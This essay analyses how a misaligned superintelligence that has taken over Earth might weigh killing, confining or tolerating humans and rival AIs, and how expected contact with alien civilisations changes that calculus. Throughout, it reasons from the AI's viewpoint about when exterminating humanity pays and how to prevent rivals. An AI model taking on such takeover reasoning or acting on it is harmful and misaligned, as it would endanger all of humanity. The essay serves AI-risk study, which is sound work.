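# How expecting to meet alien superintelligences might change an AI's treatment of humans and rival AIs

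## Why might a misaligned AI want to remove its rivals on Earth?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and inventing new technology. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Many AI safety researchers worry that people will build a misaligned superintelligence and lose control of the planet to it, an outcome they call an AI takeover.

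*The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that misalignment could be the usual case. Developers train a modern AI by automatically adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals. They cannot tell from the finished network what it will pursue once it is cleverer than they are. A goal here means only an outcome that the system persistently steers towards. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers towards a win whatever its opponent does, without any feelings about winning. An AI that steers the world towards some outcome with the same persistence would treat people who got in its way as obstacles.

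Suppose a misaligned superintelligence has taken over and holds effectively all power on Earth, but several billion people are still alive. They cannot beat it, but they know how to build another superintelligence, which would have its own goals. Here, an "Earth-born rival" means such a second AI, and "prevention" means the first AI's efforts to stop one from arising. Killing everyone is one method of prevention. Whether the AI would use it depends on what the alternatives would require, and perhaps also on whom else it expects to deal with, including alien-built superintelligences that it might not meet until the far future.

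### Soares's argument

The best-known statement of the motive is *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of MIRI on the discussion forum LessWrong. It discusses why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would bother to kill them. Soares first argues that the AI would want resources. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and if it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. His next argument, which does not depend on humans owning anything useful, runs roughly as follows.

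1. Humans who have just built one superintelligence can build another, if nobody stops them.
2. Humans alone are no match for the first AI, but their next superintelligence might be a problem for it.
3. Killing humans is easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever they build next.

The AI could instead let people live and monitor them. Soares thinks, as he explains in a footnote, that taking humans apart sounds much easier than running a monitoring system that catches every attempt to build a competitor while the people being watched try to subvert it.

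The argument's strength depends heavily on the first AI's lead. One commenter on the post pointed out that a superintelligence is far better than humanity at building superintelligences, so it has more to fear from its own successors drifting away from its goals than from rivals humans might build. Killing people would not reduce that danger. Another commenter replied, fairly, that an AI can face both dangers at once. A third thought that an AI that had seized all the world's computing hardware would have little to fear from a latecomer, and that the cases where an AI kills people only out of fear of a second AI form a narrow range. If the first AI already owns the chips and the power stations, humans would have to build its rival in secret with whatever hardware they could find, and the newcomer would then have to catch up with an opponent that had kept improving. The second step of the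 argument looks much stronger if the first AI has only barely gained power.

### What would it cost to guard humanity?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run consequences of advanced AI, replied to the footnote in the comments below Soares's post. He wrote that the AI could keep several superintelligent guards for every living human. The guards would not use much energy compared with the humans' own metabolism, and would take less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. They could also staff the human habitat. The AI would not need to invent anything new, since the guards would be copies of the secure AI and robotic systems it already ran everywhere else.

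A human body runs on about 100 watts. If each of eight billion people had five guards that also drew 100 watts apiece, the guards would need four trillion watts. The sun puts out nearly 400 trillion trillion watts, so policing everyone would take about one part in a hundred trillion of one star's output, and an AI that expands into space will have many stars.

But four trillion watts is also roughly all the electricity that the world generates today. An AI that has won control of Earth and built nothing yet in space would notice that bill. It could get by with cruder measures in the meantime. Commenters on Soares's post suggested taking everyone's advanced chips, or wrecking the technological infrastructure, on the grounds that eight billion people without industry will not produce a superintelligence any time soon. (The commenter who proposed the wrecking conceded that most of those people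 depend on global supply chains to stay alive, so for them the difference might be small.)

Soares's worry in the footnote is at least as much about whether guards would work as about the resources they would need. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, estimated in the same discussion that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If we take both upper limits at face value and assume that a break-out would lose the AI everything, the expected loss from the remaining risk is up to a billionth of its resources, a thousand times what it would use on guarding. Soares and Shulman therefore disagree mainly about whether guarding would fail, and hardly about the resources it would take. Shulman's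 remark about copies matters most here, because an AI that cannot trust its guards would have the same problem in its factories and fleets, and killing humans would not solve it.

That reply assumes an AI already secure in its power. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the safety organisation Redwood Research, treats the earlier period separately. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive through the AI's industrial expansion would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually reach. But he also thinks that an AI without total dominance might slightly or significantly improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most people. One reader of the piece argued on LessWrong that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole has to worry about missiles, sabotage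 and a competing AI, and that an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

Greenblatt was not persuaded that using the virus would benefit the AI. Mass killing invites a violent response and adds uncertainty, and an AI that is slowly gathering control may do better by waiting until people's survival no longer affects its prospects. Levin expects humans to fight back, and so predicts in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that either relatively few people die or everyone does. On any of these accounts, humans are in danger while the AI is strong enough to kill them but too weak to ignore them. Soares's footnote is plausible for that period, but Shulman's argument is more convincing for the long era afterwards.

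Even then, part of Soares's argument holds. Confinement takes some resources and is slightly unreliable, so an AI with no interest at all in human survival would kill humans rather than guard them. It would need some positive reason, however slight, to confine them instead. Christiano considers slight reasons quite likely, and notes that a trillionth of humanity's own resources comes to about $100 a year, far less than people spend on causes they barely care about. A critic of Greenblatt's notes objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and that an AI which mildly likes having humans around may like a galaxy more. Greenblatt answered that he meant caring enough to give up a small fraction of one's wealth, however large that wealth becomes. Whether an AI would care in that way is an open question, and the answer determines whether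 it would give up the resources needed to keep humans alive.

### The options in order of cost

Soares compares killing people with two alternatives, hardening the AI's infrastructure and policing humanity. The table gives a slightly longer list of options, ranked from least to most demanding for an AI that already holds power.

| Option | Cost to the AI | Do humans survive? | Does a rival arise? |
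|---|---|---|---|
| Kill humans | Almost nothing once the AI is secure; a risk of retaliation before then | No | No |
| Confinement | Perhaps a billionth of its resources or less, plus a small risk of escape | Yes | Only if the guards fail |
| Allow a rival and fight it | War damage, and some chance of losing everything | Uncertain | Yes |
| Allow a rival and split resources with it | A large share, given up for good | Only if the deal provides for them | Yes |

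Confinement means keeping humans alive but under watch, with limits that stop them from building another AI. Soares, who considers this outcome unlikely, describes it as humanity being kept forever at a low level of technology within the solar system. Shulman replied that the AI could avoid both restrictions while giving up little, leaving humans with a small share of resources. The only thing it could not safely let them do is build a competing AI.

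The rival problem alone does not show that a secure AI would kill anyone. The AI would act against humans because they can build rival AIs, and confining humans would remove that ability without killing them.

Fighting the rival and splitting the galaxies with it both involve much larger losses. Let *p* be the chance that the first AI loses a war with its rival, and *d* the fraction of the total value that the war destroys. If the AI values every galaxy equally, it can expect to keep (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of the total by fighting. If it gives the rival a share *s* instead, it keeps 1 − *s*. With a 5 per cent chance of defeat and 5 per cent damage, fighting leaves it about 90 per cent on average, so it should refuse any deal that gives the rival more than about a tenth. If the two are equally likely to win, war leaves each with less than half on average, and an equal split is better for both.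 The table ranks fighting above splitting only because the first AI has a head start. Waiting until the rival has grown would reverse that ranking, which gives the first AI a reason to act early.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sketches one possible split in its fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). A Chinese AI obtains a stolen copy of a more capable American one. Both are misaligned, and they agree to something like a corporate merger, forming a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies of each, so intermingled that neither can defect. A LessWrong comment on the scenario describes a later treaty over space, which limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources and the other to 50 per cent. Another superintelligence enforces the limits, and the remainder is distributed through human institutions. The scenario is fiction,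 so it isn't evidence that AIs would make such deals, but it gives an idea of how much could be at stake.

Theorists also discuss a more thorough arrangement, the values handshake, in which two AIs avoid conflict by both adopting a weighted mix of their goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the first is three times as strong. After the handshake, both give paperclips three quarters of the weight and staples one quarter. If both have really changed their goals, neither would gain by cheating. But the paperclip AI has still given up a great deal compared with ruling alone.

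Sparing humans might take a billionth of everything an AI could otherwise have, while letting a rival take a quarter would mean giving up 250 million times as much. A motive strong enough to make the AI spare humans may therefore be far too weak to make it tolerate a rival. The presence of rivals also doesn't necessarily make humans safer. AIs might tolerate one another without sparing humans. As one of Soares's commenters observed, several AIs could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Greenblatt adds that AIs that cannot coordinate may race each other to industrialise, in which case any AI that slows down for humans' sake could lose a substantial part of its share.

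### When do the powerful hold back?

Economists have long studied relations between strong and weak parties, usually with kings and bandits in mind. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies their models to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. This AI wants paperclips and needs zinc to make them, so it must either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it.

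If humans can punish theft and would be better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys what it wants instead of stealing it. If they cannot punish theft but can flee to another superintelligence's territory, a "market for theft" appears, in which the AI takes only a little at a time so as not to drive its victims away. In the scene described above, nobody can punish the AI, and by preventing rival superintelligences, it leaves humans nowhere to flee.

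Patience remains. A sole ruler can seize everything now, for a gain of *S*, after which demoralised humans produce so little that it can take only *s* in each later period. Or it can tax them, taking a moderate *T* every time. Thompson shows that taxing is the better policy when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period relative to this one. If seizure yields 10, later pickings 2 and the tax 6, the AI taxes whenever δ is at least one half. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be far more patient than that. Even an AI that gets only one chance to take may restrain itself, in his last case, because humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires punishment, exit and patience all to fail together.

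The result depends on human output being worth having, an assumption Soares rejects. Thompson defends it by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI may be better than humans at making zinc, but its computing power is worth more elsewhere, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. This argument works as long as the AI takes the humans' existence as fixed, but the AI Soares imagines can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it doesn't have to pay. Comparative advantage offers humans little protection against an AI with that kind of technology. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived and which survive now largely because some humans enjoy them.

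The humans in Thompson's model can also work, flee or withhold their labour, but they cannot build another superintelligence. Suppose they can, and that in each period there is a chance *h* that they succeed and the first AI loses its income. The value of taxing them for ever then falls from *T*/(1 − δ) to *T*/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)). For a very patient AI with δ at 0.999, a 1 per cent chance per period cuts that value from 1,000 times the tax per period to about 91 times. The AI's patience was supposed to protect productive humans, but it also gives the AI a reason to fear what they might build, because it cares about the future income it could lose. Its natural response is to keep them working but away from computers. With this change, Thompson's model gives the AI a reason to confine humans rather than kill them, provided that their work is worth something to it, but no reason to tolerate a rival.

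These estimates of what the AI would give up under each option assume that it faces only humans and whatever they might build. Alien superintelligences could change the estimates. Killing and confinement are so close in value to the AI that a small inducement might move it from the first to the second, such as the chance that some alien would trade for living humans or for records of them. To move it from confinement to sharing with an Earth-born rival, the prospect of meeting aliens would have to be worth roughly a quarter of everything the AI could ever own. Which entries in the ranking change if the AI expects to meet aliens, and does any entry change by that much?

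## When would an AI from Earth meet alien superintelligences?

The prospect of meeting aliens can influence an AI only if the AI has some idea of how likely the meeting is, when it would happen, and how strong the aliens would be. Astronomers have found no sign of aliens, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence. The usual starting point is the "grabby aliens" model. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a civilisation as grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the territory it holds and stops others like ours from arising there. The model applies equally to living creatures and machines, so a misaligned AI that took over Earth and spread through space would count as grabby, as would its alien counterparts.

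### Why humans look early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but about 95 per cent of stars last longer than the sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support life, most of the time in which civilisations could appear is still to come.

The puzzle gets much worse under the "hard steps" model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a transition that evolution must make before a civilisation can appear, and that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origins of life and of complex cells are popular candidates. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance that it has happened by a much earlier time *T* is about *T*/*a*. If a planet needs *n* such steps in sequence, its chance of completing them all by then is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies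 the chance by 64. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human tumour typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps from the timing of events on Earth. On the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however difficult each one was. If there are *n* steps and the habitable window lasts *W* years, each step takes *W*/(*n* + 1) years on average, and the same average time is left at the end. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four steps. Life took about 400 million years to appear, which suggests about twelve. The model uses six as a cautious middle value and treats three to twelve as plausible.

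If evolution needs six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Almost all civilisations should therefore arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless evolution needs fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

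They explain the oddity with a deadline. If grabby civilisations will fill the universe fairly soon, the late civilisations on long-lived planets will never arise. Anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before the deadline, as humans did.

### Three parameters and an empty sky

The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of a civilisation appearing rises with time, how often grabby civilisations arise, and how fast they spread. The number of hard steps determines the steepness.

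Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. They assume that humanity has some chance of giving rise to one within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of where and when such civilisations begin. The present is then roughly a random draw from their starting dates, even if people never leave the solar system. In the paper's analogy, a visitor to a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 metres has learned something about its gravity, whether or not she jumps.

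The estimate of how fast grabby civilisations expand comes from the fact that astronomers see none of them. In the simulations, grabby civilisations already control about 40 per cent of the universe when an average new one starts. Hanson concedes in *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this seems to contradict the empty sky, and he explains it by a selection effect. Very fast expanders arrive soon after they become visible, and once they have arrived, no new civilisation can arise to see them. Suppose a civilisation starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light reaches Earth after one billion years and its frontier after two, so anyone on Earth could watch it grow for a billion years. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, that period shrinks to about 110 million years. Speeds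 below a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

Their model builds on earlier ones by the physicist S. Jay Olson, who reached a compatible result. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson 2018) found that observers might see no civilisation beyond the Milky Way even if expanding life had filled a substantial fraction of the universe.

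From these three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If Earth's descendants expand too, they could meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. With a power of six and expansion at half light speed, the middle half of the simulated meetings fall between 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now. With a power of twelve and three quarters of light speed, the range is 190 million to 880 million years. In the slower scenario, only one in a hundred meetings happens within 19 million years.

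These numbers are less precise than they look. The model gives every civilisation the same speed and ignores the clustering of galaxies, and its creators call it plausibly oversimplified. They also note that if alien territory looks only subtly different from empty space, we cannot infer from the sky how fast the aliens expand. Astronomers might then see the territory's borders as long, faint circular arcs.

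### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) and let eight quantities vary, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the share of civilisations that become grabby. He found that estimates of when a meeting would happen depend heavily on an anthropic assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence.

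The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation. Suppose one possible universe contains a thousand civilisations like ours, another contains only ours, and the two seemed equally likely beforehand. The self-indication assumption makes the first a thousand times as probable as the second. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, so it favours hypotheses on which a larger share of observers are in your situation. If every observer in both universes is in a civilisation like ours, it leaves the two equally probable.

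Cook put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe below 0.1 per cent under self-indication, with all three of his starting estimates. Under self-sampling, with observers in civilisations like ours as the comparison group, the chance was 68 per cent on his optimistic estimate, 89 per cent on his middle one and 95 per cent on his pessimistic one. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling, so Cook concluded that he could not replicate their main finding.

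Cook's objection is roughly that humans look very early only if civilisations need many hard steps to arise and some planets stay habitable for a very long time. But if both were true, a typical civilisation would live on a long-lived planet, and we don't. So someone who expects to be typical should doubt that both are true, and if they aren't, humans don't look very early and we don't need aliens to explain our timing.

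Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, also on Overcoming Bias, that this repeats his own point that one has to assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets unless there is a deadline. He also objected to Cook's starting estimates, which have medians of zero, one and three hard steps and about 10 billion years for the longest habitable lifetime. Hanson puts the actual median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. When Cook tried a much longer range of lifetimes, the self-sampling chance of being alone fell to about 60 per cent.

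Hanson is right that Cook's results depend heavily on his starting estimates. But nobody knows which starting estimates are correct, which is also a reason not to treat Hanson's own meeting times as firm. In the simulated universe that best fitted Cook's evidence, aliens hold about 22 per cent of space and most likely become visible from Earth in around 1.5 billion years. In another he describes, they are much rarer and the wait is 20 billion years.

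A newer proposal would make human existence weaker evidence for a crowded universe than self-indication does. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) combines two facts about an observer, that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one selected from all observers. In its example, Alice knows she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of countries. A larger Welsh population makes it likelier that someone like Alice exists, but a larger total population makes it less likely that a random pick would be her. The overall size cancels out, so Alice learns that Wales probably contains a good share of the people, but nothing directly about how many people there are. By the same reasoning, our existence does not by itself show that the universe is crowded.

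Could a superintelligence settle the matter? It might learn far more than we know about how cells and brains evolve, and about planets around small stars. But no telescope can tell it which anthropic assumption to use. Its goals could matter as well. Cook considered agents who count the effects of every copy of themselves making the same choice. Those who care about total welfare should act as if aliens almost certainly exist, because crowded universes contain more of their copies. Those who care about average welfare should usually act as if they are alone. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in total, and reasons about its copies in this way, resembles the first group. (Cook also found that a high enough risk of destructive conflict with aliens would reverse the result, since there would be less to gain in those universes.)

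### Other explanations for the silence

Some biologists and Earth scientists doubt that the hard steps exist. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and that each may have appeared reasonably soon after conditions allowed. Humans would then be a fairly predictable product of Earth's history, and the power law would lose its justification. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative but have not refuted the older model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes both accounts, and the question is still open.

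Even without hard steps, our earliness is puzzling, because humans live in roughly the first 0.1 per cent of the era in which stars shine. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, also considers why we orbit a yellow star when more than three quarters of stars are small red dwarfs. He finds that a model in which small stars produce no observers explains the two facts about 1,600 times better than luck does. His most conservative version rules out observers around stars below about a third of the sun's mass. This is a serious rival to Hanson's explanation, but Kipping did not test it against an alien deadline, so the factor of 1,600 is not evidence against grabby aliens. Hanson and colleagues had already objected that life might take routes very different from Earth's, for example on ocean worlds, where many of the supposed problems with red dwarfs would hardly matter. Brewer and colleagues conclude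 that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon but could still appear far into the future.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models expansion without hard steps. It assumes a constant rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, a speed for those machines, and a start date. If launches began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the machines travel at a tenth of light speed, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies is enough.

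In Kipping's model, the filled fraction of the universe is 1 − exp(−*k*λ), where λ is the launch rate and *k* combines all the other factors. Starting from a half-filled universe, a launch rate ten times higher would fill 99.9 per cent of it, and a rate ten times lower would fill only about 7 per cent. Hanson's figure of 40 to 50 per cent therefore requires a launch rate within a narrow range. Self-indication gives a reason to expect a rate near that range. If civilisations like ours arise in proportion to λ and survive only in unfilled space, their number is proportional to λ exp(−*k*λ), which peaks when 63 per cent of the universe is full. Kipping notes that self-sampling gives little guidance either way. His model shows that a universe full of expanders does not require hard steps, but an AI could not use it to determine whether the expanders exist.

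All of these models assume that occupied space no longer produces observers like us. The writer Magnus Vinding questions that assumption in *Silent cosmic rulers* (2024). He imagines civilisations that expand just as far but leave little visible trace. They let life evolve in their territory but stop any newcomer from becoming powerful enough to rival them. Such civilisations could already be here, perhaps keeping quiet to avoid detection by enemies, to hold a vast civilisation together, or to study young ones.

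Vinding argues that anthropic reasoning favours this picture over Hanson's, since civilisations like ours could keep appearing inside territory controlled by quiet civilisations. The usual objection is that one defiant faction could break the silence. He answers that a much larger majority could hunt it down, and that a region's first civilisation could impose quiet rule across a billion light years. One reader suggested that quiet civilisations would expand more slowly, because capturing a star's energy is conspicuous, and so would lose ground to loud ones. Vinding claims only that his model deserves consideration, not that it is the likeliest. A stronger claim would be hard to justify, because the sky would look empty to us whether or not quiet civilisations existed.

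*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) makes quiet expansion seem less far-fetched. It argues that AI-run expansion would use small, cheap probes and avoid conspicuous engineering. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather within hours. At that speed, probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Ivliev still thinks old civilisations of this kind probably never arose within reach of us, because even quiet ones should have left something in or near the solar system.

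### What would the AI conclude?

Suppose that a misaligned AI has taken over Earth, finds Hanson's estimates roughly plausible and starts to expand into space. It would decide what to do about humans within years or decades, but would not expect to deal with aliens for hundreds of millions of years. If it valued each year even a hundred-millionth less than the one before, it would give a meeting 500 million years from now less than 1 per cent of the weight of a meeting today. Aliens would therefore matter to its decision only if it were extremely patient, far more patient than Thompson's model of taxing humans requires.

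An AI from Earth would probably meet an alien superintelligence at the border between their territories. If two civilisations start a billion light years apart and each expands at half light speed, their frontiers touch after about a billion years. Each would by then control a great many galaxies. Physics presumably limits how good an engine, a computer or a weapon can become, and after a few hundred million years of work, two superintelligences may well be close to those limits and so differ more in territory than in technology.

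The AI could not have stopped such a neighbour from arising. If grabby civilisations already hold nearly half of the universe, many of its future neighbours exist today. Even if one started tomorrow, a billion light years away, a probe from Earth travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive when that civilisation was 1.1 billion years old. By contrast, the AI could reach a rival built on Earth from the start.

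| | Earth-born rival | Alien superintelligence at a border |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | On the same planet | Perhaps a billion light years away |
| When the AI must deal with it | Within years | In about 200 million to 2 billion years |
| Strength at that point | New, with few resources | Mature, with many galaxies |
| Can the AI prevent it? | Yes, by killing or confining humans | No |

Some aliens would be closer to the left-hand column. Hanson and colleagues allow for quiet civilisations, which never expand. If only one civilisation in a thousand becomes grabby, each grabby civilisation's final territory will have contained about a thousand quiet ones on average. Many would have died out before the AI reached them, but it might find others alive and no more advanced than humans are now, and it could stop them from building rivals much as it could on Earth. Quiet civilisations are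 probably scarce nearby. On the model's middle estimates, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet ones outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one. An AI that expects to meet aliens should therefore expect peers at its borders and perhaps a few weaker civilisations inside them.

### If aliens are absent, already here or much older

If no aliens are within reach, the AI faces only the choices it would have had without them. It could not be sure of this for a very long time, because light from a fast-moving alien frontier arrives only shortly before the frontier does. It would therefore have to act on a probability, and a low one could justify confining humans much more easily than giving an Earth-born rival a large share. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a meeting at one in ten, roughly the most that Cook's middle self-sampling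 result allows. Confining humans might use a billionth of its resources, so it would be worthwhile if it improved the outcome of a meeting by a hundred-millionth of everything the AI could own. Giving the rival a quarter would be worthwhile only if it improved that outcome by two and a half times everything the AI could own, assuming that the AI values every galaxy equally.

If Vinding's quiet rulers are already here, the AI from Earth is itself the young, nearby rival that a stronger power can still stop. It would immediately have to consider how the rulers treat newcomers and whether they were watching what it did to humans. They might step in when it first tried to leave the solar system.

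Hanson's model also allows for a much older neighbour. In his slower scenario, one grabby civilisation in a hundred starts before the universe is nine billion years old, which gives it a lead of almost five billion years over anything from Earth. The earliest civilisations also tend to gain the most territory. If technology has a ceiling, the AI could still reach it before the two met, and would then bargain as a smaller power with equally good weapons. Otherwise, the older side might be able to dictate terms. It might also belong to a pact that civilisations formed before Earth existed. But it could not expand faster than light, so it could do nothing to the AI until it arrived, however old it was.

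## Does competition with aliens make Earth-born rivals more dangerous?

An AI that expects to meet aliens might treat humans and rival AIs more harshly, for three reasons. Each galaxy goes to whichever civilisation reaches it first, so the AI could lose territory by spending time on humans or a rival. Two AIs that share a home may defend it less well than one would. The second AI, or humanity, might also side with the aliens. These worries differ enormously in size, and the one about lost time is tiny.

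### What does a late start cost?

Suppose that two civilisations start a distance *D* apart and expand towards each other at the same speed *v*, through a universe in which the galaxies keep their places. If both start at once, they meet halfway after a time *T* = *D*/(2*v*). If the AI from Earth starts *d* years late, they meet at the time *t* when

*v*(*t* − *d*) + *vt* = *D*,

which gives *t* = *T* + *d*/2. By then the AI has expanded for only *T* − *d*/2 years, so its border lies closer to home by a fraction *d*/(2*T*). If it has similar neighbours on all sides, its territory shrinks in all three dimensions, and it loses about 3*d*/(2*T*) of its volume.

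If *T* is a billion years, a one-year delay loses the AI about 1.5 billionths of the galaxies it would otherwise have ended up with, or 1.5% of one galaxy if the total would have been ten million. Greenblatt expects keeping people alive to delay the AI by less than a month, which would lose it at most about an eighth of a billionth of the total.

If the neighbours arrive after 200 million years instead of a billion, each year of delay loses five times as much. The formula leaves out the expansion of the universe. Hanson and colleagues account for it by measuring distances relative to the galaxies, and they argue that a frontier keeps its speed on that measure because settlers keep stopping for local resources and setting off again. For a meeting a billion years away, correcting for expansion increases the loss from a year's delay by only a few per cent. The formula also assumes that borders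 stay where the frontiers meet, but Hanson and colleagues leave open whether the two sides would fight over them.

Delay loses an AI territory even without aliens, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), a study of how advanced civilisations could settle the universe quickly, puts the farthest reachable point about 15 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer, which loses 0.2 parts in a billion of the reachable volume. If neighbours are a billion years off, a year's delay loses seven or eight times as large a share of what the AI can get. But even at close to light speed, its territory would be less than a three-thousandth of what it could have had alone, so the delay would lose it over 400 times fewer galaxies. An AI that values every galaxy equally therefore has less reason to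 hurry in a crowded universe than in an empty one.

An AI may not want to launch at once anyway. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year later. An AI that was still improving its engines could deal with humans in the meantime.

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that speeding up our own AI development is a sensible precaution, because any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs and such an AI would threaten our survival. He writes that we may eventually fall to an alien AI if we have no general AI of our own, and that having one would give us at least a small chance.

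That is a reason to build such an AI before the aliens come, but it gives us very little reason to hurry by a year. In Hanson's slower scenario, 1% of meetings happen within 19 million years, so the chance of a meeting averages about one in two billion per year over that period. If hurrying by a year raised the chance of a misaligned takeover by even one in a million, it would add nearly 2,000 times as much danger as it removed.

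### Races that start on Earth

Paul Christiano argued in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a whole civilisation gains almost nothing in the long run by moving a couple of days faster, but an AI that moves a couple of days faster than its competitors on the same planet may end up with a much larger share of the total. To win, such an AI may strip resources that people need. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could soon gain a decisive advantage.

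A lead of a few days matters on Earth because growth there is exponential. Suppose each AI's industry doubles every week. An AI with a one-week lead has twice as much industry as its opponent for as long as the doubling lasts. Once it has used up the easy gains and is expanding through space at a fixed speed, it stays only one week of travel ahead, however long the expansion goes on. A reader called Jules argued along these lines in the comments on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, Scott Alexander's short story on Slate Star Codex about a newborn superintelligence. Jules expected a good starting position in space to matter much more than a head start.

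A lead on Earth could still decide who gets the galaxies. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place. The group with more resources can send a slightly faster probe to every target the other chooses, and arrive first. If the weaker group puts everything into a few very fast probes, the stronger group can match those too, if it knows about them in time. The weaker group's best hopes are secrecy and physical limits, since dust and radiation may cap everyone's speed.

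Aliens a billion light years away would take galaxies beyond the border where their expansion meets the AI's, but an Earth-born rival could contest every galaxy the AI wants, including the nearest ones. This gives the AI a strong reason to prevent such a rival from emerging, but that reason would be just as strong if there were no aliens.

Competition with aliens makes an Earth-born rival more dangerous if the rivalry slows the AI's expansion. Suppose a rival's early launches push the AI into sending probes 1 per cent slower than the aliens' probes. The AI would lose about 1.5 per cent of its territory, as much as if it had started ten million years late. But Hanson and colleagues expect competitive pressure to favour faster expansion, in which case an AI with no rival on Earth might expand more slowly.

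### Unity at the border

Lanchester's square law is a simple model of battle in which a force's strength is proportional to the square of its size. Suppose the AI commands three quarters of the forces from Earth, a rival commands the rest, and aliens arrive with a force as large as both combined. If the two AIs fought side by side, they would hold the aliens to a draw. If the aliens could fight the larger force first and then the smaller one, they would beat both and have about 61 per cent of their own forces left.

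The law assumes that every unit on one side can fire at the other. Forces scattered over thousands of galaxies couldn't do that, so division would probably weaken them less than the law implies, though it would still weaken them.

The rival might also change sides. An alien civilisation could promise it some of the first AI's galaxies in return for helping the aliens or staying out of the war. The first AI would then have to offer the rival more than the aliens did, or keep some of its forces back to guard against the rival. This problem would get worse as the rival's share grew, because the rival would have more to offer the aliens.

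Confined humans would have little to offer aliens. They would have no fleet, and the AI could keep its defences secret from them. They might know something about how people built and trained the AI, which aliens could perhaps use against it, but the guards who stop them from building computers could also stop them from sending messages. The fear that others might help aliens therefore strengthens the case for preventing a rival AI much more than the case for killing people.

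An AI doesn't always have to prevent a rival from emerging to keep a united front against aliens. If the two AIs had really merged their goals in a values handshake, the aliens couldn't bribe one to turn against the other.

Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that a strong world government might ban interstellar colonies altogether, because colonies light years away are hard to govern. Even one colony that escaped control and started expanding would defeat the purpose of the ban. A civilisation that restrained itself in this way would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one, but Hanson thinks its rulers may give little weight to a threat that is perhaps a billion years away.

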